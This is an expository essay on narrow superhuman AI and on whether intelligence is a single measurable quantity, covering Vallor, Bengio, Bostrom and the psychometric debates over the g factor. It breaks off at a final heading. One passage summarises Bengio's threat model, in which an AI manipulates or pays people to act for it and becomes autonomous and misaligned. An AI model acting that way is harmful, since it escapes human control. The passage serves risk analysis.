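# Narrow superhuman machines and the critique of intelligence as a single measurable quantity

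## What is the worry about machines that are superhuman in narrow ways?

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it can do almost nothing else. Chess programs are similarly lopsided. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without studying human games and, after less than a day of training, decisively beat Stockfish, the reigning computer champion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a sceptical essay on AI forecasts, offers a bet that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, given a full day to agree on each move, won one. Nobody has played that match. The essay's larger point is that little changed outside chess as a result of AlphaZero's success.

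Two arguments about AI start from machines that are superhuman in narrow ways. The first is that machines that far exceed people in memory, calculation and speed of decision, but little else, may come to run society or share it with us. The second is that people build and judge AI badly when they treat intelligence as a single quantity.

### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI is a system that performs well on one task or a small range of tasks. Examples include chess programs and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classes AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts these shapes more accurately than the most capable scientists. The paper adds that computers surpassed people at floating-point arithmetic long before AlphaFold.

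Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, though writers differ widely on how capable it must be. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, distinguishes a weak form, which performs general tasks at the level of an average person, from a full form, which does roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond without help. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also uses an expert standard in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he defines AGI as a system as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task, excluding physical work.

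The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) quotes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), names some of the domains, including general wisdom and social skills. Both definitions leave open whether such an intellect would be conscious. A machine that is superhuman only at recall and calculation is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's main sense. He also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, however, and *AI as IA* gives AlphaZero as an example.

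A narrow conception of intelligence is the view that intelligence consists of a few abilities, such as recall, calculation and puzzle solving. This view is distinct from narrow AI. An engineer can build a chess program without holding it, and someone can apply it to a system that isn't narrow, such as a language model that drafts contracts, writes code and translates, by rating the system purely on its puzzle scores. The distinction matters more as the technology changes. The Google DeepMind paper describes a clear trend from specialised systems to flexible, general ones, so a worry about narrow AI alone would be going out of date. The worry still applies to how people measure intelligence, and to general systems whose abilities are very uneven, which the philosopher Susan Schneider calls savant systems.

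### The worry in four steps

The worry is easier to test in pieces. Put together from several writers, it runs like this:

1. AI researchers count a few abilities as intelligence.
2. Machines extend those abilities far past human level.
3. People hand authority and resources to whatever scores well on them.
4. The abilities left out of the count, such as moral judgement, empathy and self-reflection, lose standing.

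Any of these steps could be false while the others are true. Step 1 depends on why psychologists described intelligence with one number (the g factor, which summarises how people's scores on different tests correlate) and how the idea of a single intelligence entered AI research. It also depends on whether "smarter than humans" means anything if intelligence has many dimensions. Step 2 depends on whether the abilities of AI systems rise together and which human abilities machines have magnified so far. Step 3 depends on whether narrow superhuman abilities can add up to a society of powerful machines. Steps 3 and 4 are both affected by whether scoring AI on one scale distorts how people build and judge it.

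Some writers would welcome step 2. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities, and argues that the best artificial systems need not share our particular mix. It proposes machines that quickly become superhuman at whichever tasks are important. *Keep the Future Human* favours competent, narrow and controllable tools for safety reasons. If these writers are right, being superhuman at one thing does not make a machine harmful, and trouble can only start at step 3, through what people entrust to it.

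The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith came closest to stating steps 3 and 4 outright. His 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes reckoning, the "calculative prowess" at which computers excel, from judgement, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and fitted to the situation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, quotes him as terrified that people would rely on reckoning systems where the situation demands judgement, and that people impressed by reckoning would expect more of it, and less of anything else, from human minds.

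In *Brian Cantwell Smith on what alarms him*, an interview with Brocklehurst (2018), Smith predicted that this would come about because people would lower their standards. They would redefine teaching children or giving medical guidance as the part that a machine can do, and stop asking whether a machine can do either well. He was fairly relaxed about giving machines suitable work, such as calculating pi to a million decimals, but thought a person should teach ethics to schoolchildren. An X-ray may need both, with software classifying the image and an experienced doctor saying what it means for the patient's life.

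*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay on Smith's book and one other, objects that his notion of judgement is highly idealised and so settles less than he thought about when to use AI. It also points out that the fear of calculation displacing judgement is older than AI. The first objection seems to me to be about the standard of comparison. Few human decisions reach Smith's ideal, as he admitted himself, using driving as his example. A fair test would compare the machine with the person who would otherwise do the job.

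Step 3 does have some plausible instances. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a paper on language technology in emergencies, lists "superhuman intelligence" among the common misconceptions about AI. A system that recalls facts on more topics than an encyclopedia covers looks superhuman, so people who need to reach speakers of other languages turn to it for translation, assuming that they have no better option. Its recall is real, but it leads them to trust the system in translation, an ability it may lack. They confuse a system that supports a language with one that supports it well, and in an emergency that mistake can be dire.

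### Vallor's argument, and Bengio's reply

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, gives the fullest defence of step 4. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* recounts her exchange with Bengio at a machine learning conference in September 2023. Her keynote had attacked the description of AI as "superhuman", and his presentation, which followed, used it repeatedly. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". Before she could finish, he asked, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a machine made of silicon should be unable to perform the computations that a brain performs.

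Vallor grants more of this than one might expect. She rejects computational theories of the mind, but she finds it conceivable that brains do some kind of biological computation. What shocked her was that Bengio would not, at first, agree that human intelligence includes a rich set of capacities beyond those of current AI tools. The disagreement, she concluded, was about people and not about machine learning. (He came back to her question later in the session in a more conciliatory mood, and she says she is still not sure what he believes.)

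Vallor then argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Cheetahs and airplanes are faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves and doubts as we do, only more intensely, and not because of his strength, since a forklift can also lift heavy things. On Vallor's account, AI systems don't feel or understand anything, so they can count as superhuman only if being human amounts to completing tasks. By that standard, there have been superhuman machines since the Second World War, when Britain's Colossus computer cracked a code faster than people could. Bengio's definition does require a machine to outperform people at "a vast array of tasks", and Colossus did so at only one. Vallor thinks a longer list of tasks makes no difference, because the definition would still reduce people to task-completers.

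Vallor finds the same reduction in definitions of AGI. IBM still describes AGI as a machine with intelligence equal to humans and a self-aware consciousness, while OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vallor calls the change a bait-and-switch because it drops whatever has no market price from the definition of intelligence. She connects this with industrial employers' much older habit of treating workers as inefficient machines, which labour and human rights movements resisted in the name of dignity and justice. Machines that produce fluent language and images now make the employers' view persuasive again. She reports that someone in an audience will answer "But so are we" in all seriousness when told that ChatGPT merely generates expected patterns of words.

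Despite these concerns, she wants AI to be used for dangerous work, administration and the analysis of complex systems such as climate. She also hopes that, because AI has so little experience, people will return to what it lacks, much as home cooking regained prestige after the microwave.

The weakest part of the argument is its objection to the word "superhuman". People speak of superhuman strength without meaning that its owner also grieves more deeply, and researchers call a machine superhuman at a single task with no view of human nature in mind. The objection to definitions is stronger because OpenAI's wording does confine the target to paid work, although a company could adopt that as a commercial goal without thinking that it captures intelligence. The claim that such talk erodes people's understanding of themselves is empirical, and the evidence for it is thin. Vallor cites the remark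 from the audience and a decline in young Americans' love of reading, which could have many causes.

Bengio's published answer leaves human nature aside and concerns danger. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls an AI "superdangerous" if it is superhuman and would seriously threaten humanity were it to have the wrong goals. The skills that would make it so include strategic reasoning, persuasion, the invention of new technologies and hacking. It need not beat people on every front. A virus has hardly any intelligence, he notes, and could still destroy humanity; a machine with a command of language and no robot body could manipulate people, or pay them, to act for it. He gives a rough formula for the risk:

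P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

A is the event that within ten years people know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. B is that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, C is that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and D is that existing defences hold. The middle term of the formula is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. If A, B, C and D each have a probability of one half, the result is about 19 per cent. The formula does not consider whether the machine has an inner life. Bengio defends this omission in a later essay, arguing that consciousness may not be needed for AGI and that capabilities and intentions will matter most. He concedes that AI is not intelligent in the way humans are, but considers that a distraction in a discussion of catastrophic risk.

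Bengio's argument succeeds as a reply about danger, but Vallor had not denied the danger. She shares his alarm about putting powerful, unreliable systems into infrastructure and defence, and says only that the case for alarm doesn't need the word "superhuman". His argument makes steps 2 and 3 more troubling, because an incomplete set of abilities is enough for serious harm, but it does not address step 4.

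### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

If capability is what counts, it matters in which way a machine exceeds us. Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on problems that they can split up and solve in parallel.
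- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, and need not be faster at the things they can.

Speed and number magnify something that people already have, a mind in the first case and a group of minds in the second. Quality is supposed to be a difference like that between humans and other animals. The guide uses the task of finding a fact on the internet to show how different speed and number are. Someone who thinks and acts ten times faster finds the fact ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner.

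Bostrom holds that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time develop the technology for the other two. Yorick Wilks, an AI researcher, found this odd. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) observes that very fast calculators have existed for decades and no one considers them intelligent. He adds that AI has improved through theories, algorithms and larger capacity, not through faster processing by itself. That last claim has held up only in part. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute the growth in usable computing power to better hardware and heavier spending on it, as well as more efficient algorithms, and find that capabilities have followed that growth quite predictably. The calculator is also a poor counterexample to Bostrom, because his speed superintelligence is a whole human mind run fast.

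The machines in step 2 are a good example of the narrow case, though. They magnify part of a mind, and nothing in Bostrom's argument implies that speeding up one part will make the rest grow. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay on machine intelligence, moves rather quickly from machines' enormous lead in arithmetic to the claim that there is no reason in principle why they could not lead by as much in general reasoning. That may be true, but the lead in arithmetic is not evidence either way. Wilks recalls that Seymour Papert, one of the early figures in AI, called the pursuit of superhuman functions the "superhuman-human fallacy". Papert thought ordinary human activity was the harder problem.

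### Who would the "superbeings" be?

The worry is about superhuman beings in society, a phrase that could refer to three things. The first is the machines themselves, as in Bengio's scenarios.

The second is people augmented by machines. Erler and Müller use "intellectual augmentation" for any technology that improves someone's decisions or mental performance, whether or not it changes the person. A calculator, for example, helps its user get the right answer by doing the reasoning, without changing the user's own ability at arithmetic. Erler and Müller suspect that most near-term AI will be of this kind. Brain–computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a computer, might change the person more. Elon Musk has promoted them, arguing that people must merge with AI or become obsolete, but Erler and Müller find the details of that merger unclear. Until it happens, an augmented person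 is an ordinary person with access to a tool, and whoever controls that access also controls the superhuman ability.

The third is firms and states equipped with AI. Bostrom argued in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The reading-group guide adds that organisations are slow. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee may react at once, but any intelligence the company itself applies to the theft went into procedures written months or years before.

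AI could remove some of that slowness at low cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a workload costing a billion dollars now would cost about 15,000 dollars in eight years. They argue that this would make today's machine abilities a commodity even if the best systems stopped improving. Bengio fears that corporations with AGI would co-opt their governments, and that governments would use it to oppress their own people. In such a society, the people who already run the organisation would keep their authority without needing to give machines any, and they would have far more memory, calculation and speed at their disposal than anyone outside.

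## Why did psychologists describe intelligence with one number, and who objects?

Psychologists described intelligence with one number because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Memory, calculation and speed of decision are different abilities, so it isn't obvious that one number could cover them all, but this correlation between test scores is one of the most secure findings in psychology. After more than a century, researchers still disagree about what causes it and whether the g factor, the number that summarises it, corresponds to anything in the mind.

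### Spearman's finding

Charles Spearman was an officer in the British army until he took up psychology at the age of 34. While still a graduate student, Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared pupils' standing in four school subjects with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. He used correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two sets of scores go together. Zero means no tendency either way, and 1 means a perfect match. At one preparatory school he found these:

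| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern that psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman also noticed that they shrink almost steadily from left to right and from top to bottom. This suggested to him that every activity draws on one common ingredient, in different amounts. He estimated that the ingredient accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in classics, 74 per cent in mathematics and 49 per cent in music.

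Those estimates are so high partly because Spearman corrected them for errors of measurement. At a village school, ratings of the children's intelligence correlated with tests of their senses at only 0.38 on average. Different ratings of intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.55, and the tests of the senses at 0.25. Correcting for this by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25 gives roughly 1. Spearman tried the method on a target with numbered bands, where a man and a woman each aimed at the same bands in the same order. The numbers they hit correlated at 0.52, and the correction raised this to 1.00, the correct figure because their aims were identical.

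With so few children, though, the method is unreliable. At the other school it gave a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible because correlations cannot exceed 1. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits the 1904 papers with founding both factor analysis and the standard theory of test reliability, but notes that the samples were very small.

Spearman was more careful in 1904 than his later reputation suggests. He attributed the correlations to a common "Function (or group of Functions)" and declined to discuss what it consisted of. He also recorded an exception, in which two Latin exercises correlated with two French ones at 0.86 after correction rather than 1, so each pair shared something the other lacked. He proposed only later that the common function was a kind of mental energy.

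### Extracting a common factor

Take four tests, and suppose that every pair of them correlates at 0.5. Put all four on the same scale, so that each has a variance (a measure of how much scores differ between people) of 1 and the total is 4. Then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or one could inflate the variance just by choosing bigger weights. Since the tests are alike, each gets a weight of one half, and the variance of the sum is

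¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5

The four ones are the tests' own variances, and the twelve halves are the six correlations, each counted twice. The shortcut 1 + 3(0.5) also gives 2.5, which is 62.5 per cent of the total variance of 4. Statisticians call this weighted sum the first principal component, and its variance the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each.

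Factor analysis is slightly different. It treats each score as a common factor multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part that belongs to that test alone. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading must be √0.5, or about 0.71, so the common factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance. The component's extra 12.5 percentage points come from the tests' separate parts, which the weighted sum also includes. When the scores come from a varied set of mental tests, the common factor is the g factor.

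Heene (2008), in *A Rejoinder to Mackintosh*, objects to treating a large first factor as a discovery, because the first component by definition accounts for more variance than any other. But the definition doesn't determine how large its share is. If the four tests had been unrelated, the first eigenvalue would have been 1, or 25 per cent of the variance. The discovery is that the correlations are positive, which the factor summarises.

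A factor can summarise data without describing a cause. When the statistician Cosma Shalizi analysed ten attributes of car models, the leading factor amounted to whether a car is bigger or smaller than average, but nobody would say that bigness causes a car's weight. Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, also generated a thousand sets of random positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. The usual range for real tests is 40 to 60 per cent according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), although Shalizi puts the typical figure nearer a third.

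### Many small causes can look like one

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, spent much of his career arguing that Spearman's correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains a thousand small processes, which Thomson called bonds, and a person's skill at one is unrelated to their skill at any other. Each test draws on a random share of the bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their skill at each bond the test uses. Test A uses 500 bonds, test B 600 and test C 700.

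By chance, A and B will have about 300 processes in common. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 500 × 600, which comes to 0.55. More generally, two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the processes correlate at about

r = √(p₁ × p₂)

so A and C correlate at 0.59, and B and C at 0.65. One factor with loadings of √0.5, √0.6 and √0.7 reproduces all three values exactly.

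Any three tests like these will fit one factor, however, because there are three loadings to adjust and only three correlations to match. Spearman's school therefore used a stricter check that needs four tests. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a product of the two pairs' correlations. If one factor lies behind the tests, the three products should be equal, so the differences between them, called tetrad differences, should be zero. A test D that uses 800 of the processes correlates with A, B and C at 0.63, 0.69 and 0.75, which makes all three products 0.41. Thomson's imaginary mind therefore passes Spearman's check. It also fits more closely than the data from the pupils Spearman studied, whose products for classics, French, English and mathematics are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47.

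Shalizi ran the same kind of model on a larger scale, with 2,766 independent abilities, eleven tests and a thousand simulated people. A single factor described 48 per cent of the variance, and a standard statistical test found no sign that a second was necessary. (He reran it a thousand times, and the average was lower, at 29 per cent.)

Defenders of Spearman have replied that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, points out that any bond can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability. The shares p₁ and p₂ serve as loadings. On this view, Thomson replaced one g with many small ones and did not explain how a mind would recruit the right number of them for a problem or combine their partial answers.

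Tredoux is right that Thomson's model contains a g, but it isn't the single cause that Spearman had in mind. In Thomson's model, the total of all a person's processes correlates with each test at exactly the square root of the share of processes that the test draws on, which is the test's loading on the factor. This total corresponds to g, and people do differ in it. But two people can reach the same total with quite different strengths, and nothing in either person makes the separate processes good or bad together.

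Thomson's model has harder problems with the data. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, report three objections from the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests load highly on g, though they ought to draw on few processes. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest. Shalizi adds that the model fits a single factor too well, since real test batteries such as the widely used Wechsler scales do not fit one.

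Spearman's original theory fails it too. Later versions of both theories allow for additional factors, and according to *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), an updated bonds model and the g model are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about the brain. More correlations of the same kind will therefore not show which model is right. Shalizi's notes, *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggest that the geometry of the scores might. A few factors would confine people's expected scores to a flat surface with fewer dimensions than there are tests, while thousands of bonds apparently would not.

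### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson's bonds never affect one another. Van der Maas and colleagues drop that assumption and begin with an analogy. Imagine that a survey of lakes finds that those with cleaner water also have more plants, more fish and a greater variety of both. A biologist would not have to conclude that lakes differ in some general lake factor, because the parts of an ecosystem support one another. Abilities may do the same as a child develops. Better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, for instance, and good strategies make better use of memory. This theory is called mutualism, and its equation for the growth of one ability is

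dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present level of ability i, aᵢ sets its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. Mᵢⱼ is the amount of help that it gets from another ability, j. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

or in words, when an ability has reached its own limit plus the help of all the others.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated a thousand people with sixteen abilities each, and drew every person's limits independently. Without help between abilities, the correlations were close to zero. When they set every M, the strength of that help, to 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and one factor fitted them well. The average limit was 3, but the abilities settled at around 12, so most of each person's final level came from help. They then removed the help and made the limits correlate at 0.5, as a believer in g would expect, and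 the results looked almost the same.

People in the mutualism simulation differ overall because some draw slightly higher limits on average, and the help between abilities spreads this advantage. One person may owe a high score to an exceptional memory and another to language. The correlations stayed mostly positive even when about a fifth of the links between abilities were harmful. When the researchers made help strong within four groups of abilities and weak between them, they got four group factors with a general factor above them, which is much closer to real test results than what Thomson's original model produced.

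Unlike the bonds, mutualism makes a prediction about growth that researchers can check by testing the same people twice. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than g theory did. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight, in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*. These studies are the best evidence for any alternative to g, but they cover only two abilities, and the researchers did not experimentally raise one ability to see whether the other also rose.

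Process overlap theory instead returns to Thomson's idea of shared processes and specifies which ones matter. Kovacs and Conway proposed it in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) to explain the positive manifold without identifying g with general intelligence. In this theory, all tests draw on the same pool of general-purpose processes, chiefly those that control attention and working memory. Tests with similar content, such as two verbal tests, also share more specialised processes, which Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain is why their scores cluster together.

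*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that, under the theory, a person can make up for a weak specialised process with another from the same domain, but cannot make up for a weak general-purpose process. Poor control of attention would therefore hold a person back on verbal, numerical and spatial problems. When Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores on these assumptions, a model with a general factor at the top fitted the scores, even though the simulation included no single general ability.

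Kovacs and Conway's theory is closer to g theory than it first appears. According to both, something that every test uses limits people's performance on all of them. Kovacs and Conway think this is several processes, and that no single one should be called intelligence.

### The case for g

This shows that correlations alone cannot establish g theory, not that the theory is false, and its supporters have other evidence. The positive manifold appears in many populations and with many kinds of test, as van der Maas and colleagues accept, but it is not quite universal. *g versus c* (2021), which compares the intelligence of individuals with that of groups, notes that many of the correlations in hundreds of published test results are low, zero or negative. It suggests removing the items responsible, since a general factor may exist without affecting every indicator.

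Shalizi regards it as circular to keep test items that correlate with existing tests and drop those that don't, because this guarantees a strong general factor. The objection has some merit, but such selection doesn't explain Spearman's table, which came from ordinary school subjects that nobody had chosen for their correlations.

A better argument for g is that different batteries lead to the same factor. Jensen and others inferred this from the similarity of the loadings, but Heene shows why that inference fails. Two batteries could have the same internal pattern of correlations even if every test in one were unrelated to every test in the other. Their loadings would then be identical, but their general factors would correlate at zero. Researchers have therefore given the same people several batteries and correlated the factors directly, and they report correlations above 0.95. This rules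 out the idea that each battery produces its own general factor, but it is still consistent with Thomson's account, because two large samples from one pool of processes would also give nearly the same total.

Scores are also stable and useful. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half of the variance in tested intelligence is stable from age 11 to about 80. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists school achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among the outcomes that g predicts. This predictive power may be all that matters to a school or an employer choosing among applicants. But it is weak evidence of a single cause, because a sum of many separate advantages also predicts success. Shalizi guesses that a score combining IQ with physical fitness and good looks would predict success even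 better, and no one would call that combination a single trait.

The American psychologist John Carroll produced the most widely accepted account of how g relates to other abilities. In a 1993 book he reanalysed several hundred sets of test results and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as memory and spatial reasoning in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities matter a great deal in this scheme, so a psychologist can believe in g without thinking that one number fully describes a person's mind.

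### Thurstone, Gardner, Sternberg and Gould

Carroll's hierarchy was partly an answer to Louis Thurstone, who in 1938 proposed seven primary mental abilities in place of one general one. Thurstone developed methods for finding several factors at once. A table of correlations determines how many factors are needed but not where to draw their axes, just as a map's grid lines can be drawn at any angle. He drew them so that each factor accounted for one group of tests, which left no general factor. But other researchers found that a general factor could also fit his data, and when he later allowed the abilities to correlate, they correlated positively. Revelle explains that analysing the abilities in the same way as the tests then produces g at a higher level.

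Spearman also conceded a point to Thurstone's side when he eventually accepted that he needed group factors. Heene considers this a refutation of Spearman's original theory. He also quotes John Horn, a leading researcher on broad abilities, who concluded in 2007 that no general factor had been found.

Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he described seven largely independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, and two personal ones, for understanding others and oneself. He relied much more on cases of brain damage, child prodigies and people with one isolated talent than on test scores. Psychometricians, who specialise in mental measurement, answer that if the intelligences were independent, the correlations between test scores would be near zero, but scores on language, mathematics and spatial reasoning do correlate.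 Even music, the best candidate for a separate intelligence, correlated with classics at 0.63 among the pupils Spearman studied.

Gardner's theory could have been true. Van der Maas and colleagues note that their own model would produce separate intelligences and no g if groups of abilities didn't help one another. The evidence is against the theory for the abilities that IQ tests cover, but there is less evidence either way for bodily skill and understanding people, because the usual tests hardly measure them. Psychologists found the positive manifold among the abilities they tested, and it would be a mistake to assume that it extends to empathy or moral judgement.

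Robert Sternberg objected that IQ tests mostly measure analytical intelligence and leave out the creative and practical intelligence that people need for new problems and everyday life. Defenders of g usually answer that it predicts job performance and income, so it can't be merely a talent for schoolwork. Spearman made a similar argument in 1904, when he reported that children's common sense outside school correlated with general intelligence at 0.98 after correction. But that figure rests on other people's impressions of a few children, and someone who thinks a child is clever may well assume the child has common sense too. The link between g and job performance is better evidence, but a separate practical ability could also contribute to performance. To show that it does, Sternberg's supporters need a test of that ability that predicts success beyond what g predicts.

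In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), which also attacked eugenicists' use of intelligence tests, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating a statistical summary as a thing in the head. Drawing on Thurstone's result, he argued that g can hardly be a physical object if it vanishes when one redraws the axes. Psychometricians reply that g returns as soon as the abilities correlate. Tredoux doesn't see what is so wrong with reification, and adds that if it is an offence, Thomson committed it many times over with his bonds.

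Science often infers things that nobody can observe directly. Even Shalizi, a severe critic of g, thinks psychologists have found compelling evidence of hidden mental structures, for example in experiments where people rotate shapes in their heads. Those experiments test what a particular structure would do. Gould's charge is fair when the only evidence for g as a thing is the correlations it was supposed to explain, but not when someone offers independent evidence of a mechanism.

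### An index or a cause

Spearman proposed mental energy as the cause of g, and later researchers proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of neurons. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that such factors play a major role in intelligence, but observe that none is generally accepted as the single cause of g. Brain size, which is easy to measure, correlates with intelligence at about 0.4 among adults, according to Tredoux.

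In the 1950 edition of his textbook, Thomson wrote that the dispute would disappear if everyone agreed that factors were only statistical coefficients, perhaps no more real than an index of the cost of living. He removed the passage a year later, but the comparison is a good one. A cost-of-living index is accurate and useful, and governments act on it, but it is calculated from prices and doesn't cause them to rise.

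Kovacs and Conway (2019) also treat IQ as an index of specific abilities, not the reflection of a general one. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, reach a similar conclusion from mutualism. If that theory is right, g has no causal role, and looking for it in the genes or the brain is useless. The title alludes to the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. His definition is reasonable for an index, which is whatever its components and weights make it, though people often quote it as a joke about circular definitions. It would be a poor definition of a cause, because a cause exists whether or not anyone has devised a test for it.

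If g is a cause, anything that raises it should raise every ability that depends on it. If g is only an index, a person who trains their vocabulary will improve it and raise the index slightly, without changing their spatial reasoning. Mutualism falls in between, because a child's gain in one ability would gradually spread to others. Current evidence firmly supports g as an index, but whether g is also a cause remains open. Studies of growth in vocabulary and reasoning count somewhat against a single cause.

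On either reading, g describes differences between people. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) points out that g theory goes further and interprets this measure as something at work inside each person. A person's skill at arithmetic is fair evidence of their skill at reasoning, because the two correlate across people. The inference does not extend to machines, which are not part of the human population.

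## How did the idea of a single intelligence enter AI research?

AI researchers mostly arrived at something like the idea of a single intelligence by choosing tasks that seemed to need intelligence, rather than by borrowing it from Spearman and his successors. The first tasks were proving theorems and playing chess, and later ones included passing exams written for people. Those choices depended on which kinds of mental work people admired, and people can stop admiring a kind of work, as they already had with arithmetic.

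### Calculation loses its standing

Schools from ancient Babylon to nineteenth-century Prussia taught calculation alongside reading and writing, and people told stories of how Leonhard Euler and Carl Friedrich Gauss showed early signs of mathematical genius in the sums they did as children. The historian Lorraine Daston describes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* how calculation lost this standing between about 1800 and 1970 and came to seem merely mechanical.

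The change began before machines could do the work. In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on how pin-makers divide their labour, and decided to divide the calculations in the same way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis turned them into long series of additions and subtractions, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the sums. Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers he thought least intelligent. The British mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could replace these workers and designed the Difference Engine to do so, but it never did.

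By the 1890s psychologists regarded people who could calculate very quickly as curiosities. Alfred Binet, who later devised the first modern intelligence test, tested one of them against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers, but he beat them all on problems with more digits. Binet concluded that such people were remarkable for their memory and power of attention.

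Calculating machines came into wide use from the 1870s, but the work still took effort. In 1929, the head of accounting at a French railway, who was obsessed with efficiency, thought he could ask the women who punched its cards to work at most six and a half hours a day, for no more than fourteen consecutive days a month. Psychologists of the period considered this kind of sustained attention to dull work the highest expression of consciousness. Employers still classed the work as mechanical, and hired women because they could pay them less. On Daston's account, people came to see the workers as mechanical rather than the machines as intelligent.

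A different skill became more important. Daston calls it analytical intelligence, the ability to break a large job into small, explicit steps. Before mechanisation, one man working for the British Nautical Almanac could be told to "Do the Moon Transit" and would hand in the finished tables four or five months later. With machines, the same job took six or seven people and at least a hundred sets of instructions, and preparation made up 20 to 30 per cent of the work. Daston sees this as a precursor to computer programming.

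Calculating machines were superhuman at a narrow mental task long before AI, and people reacted by thinking less of the task, the opposite of what Brian Cantwell Smith feared. The clerks' work lost its prestige but remained just as tiring. This one case can't show what will happen with language or reasoning.

### Logic and chess

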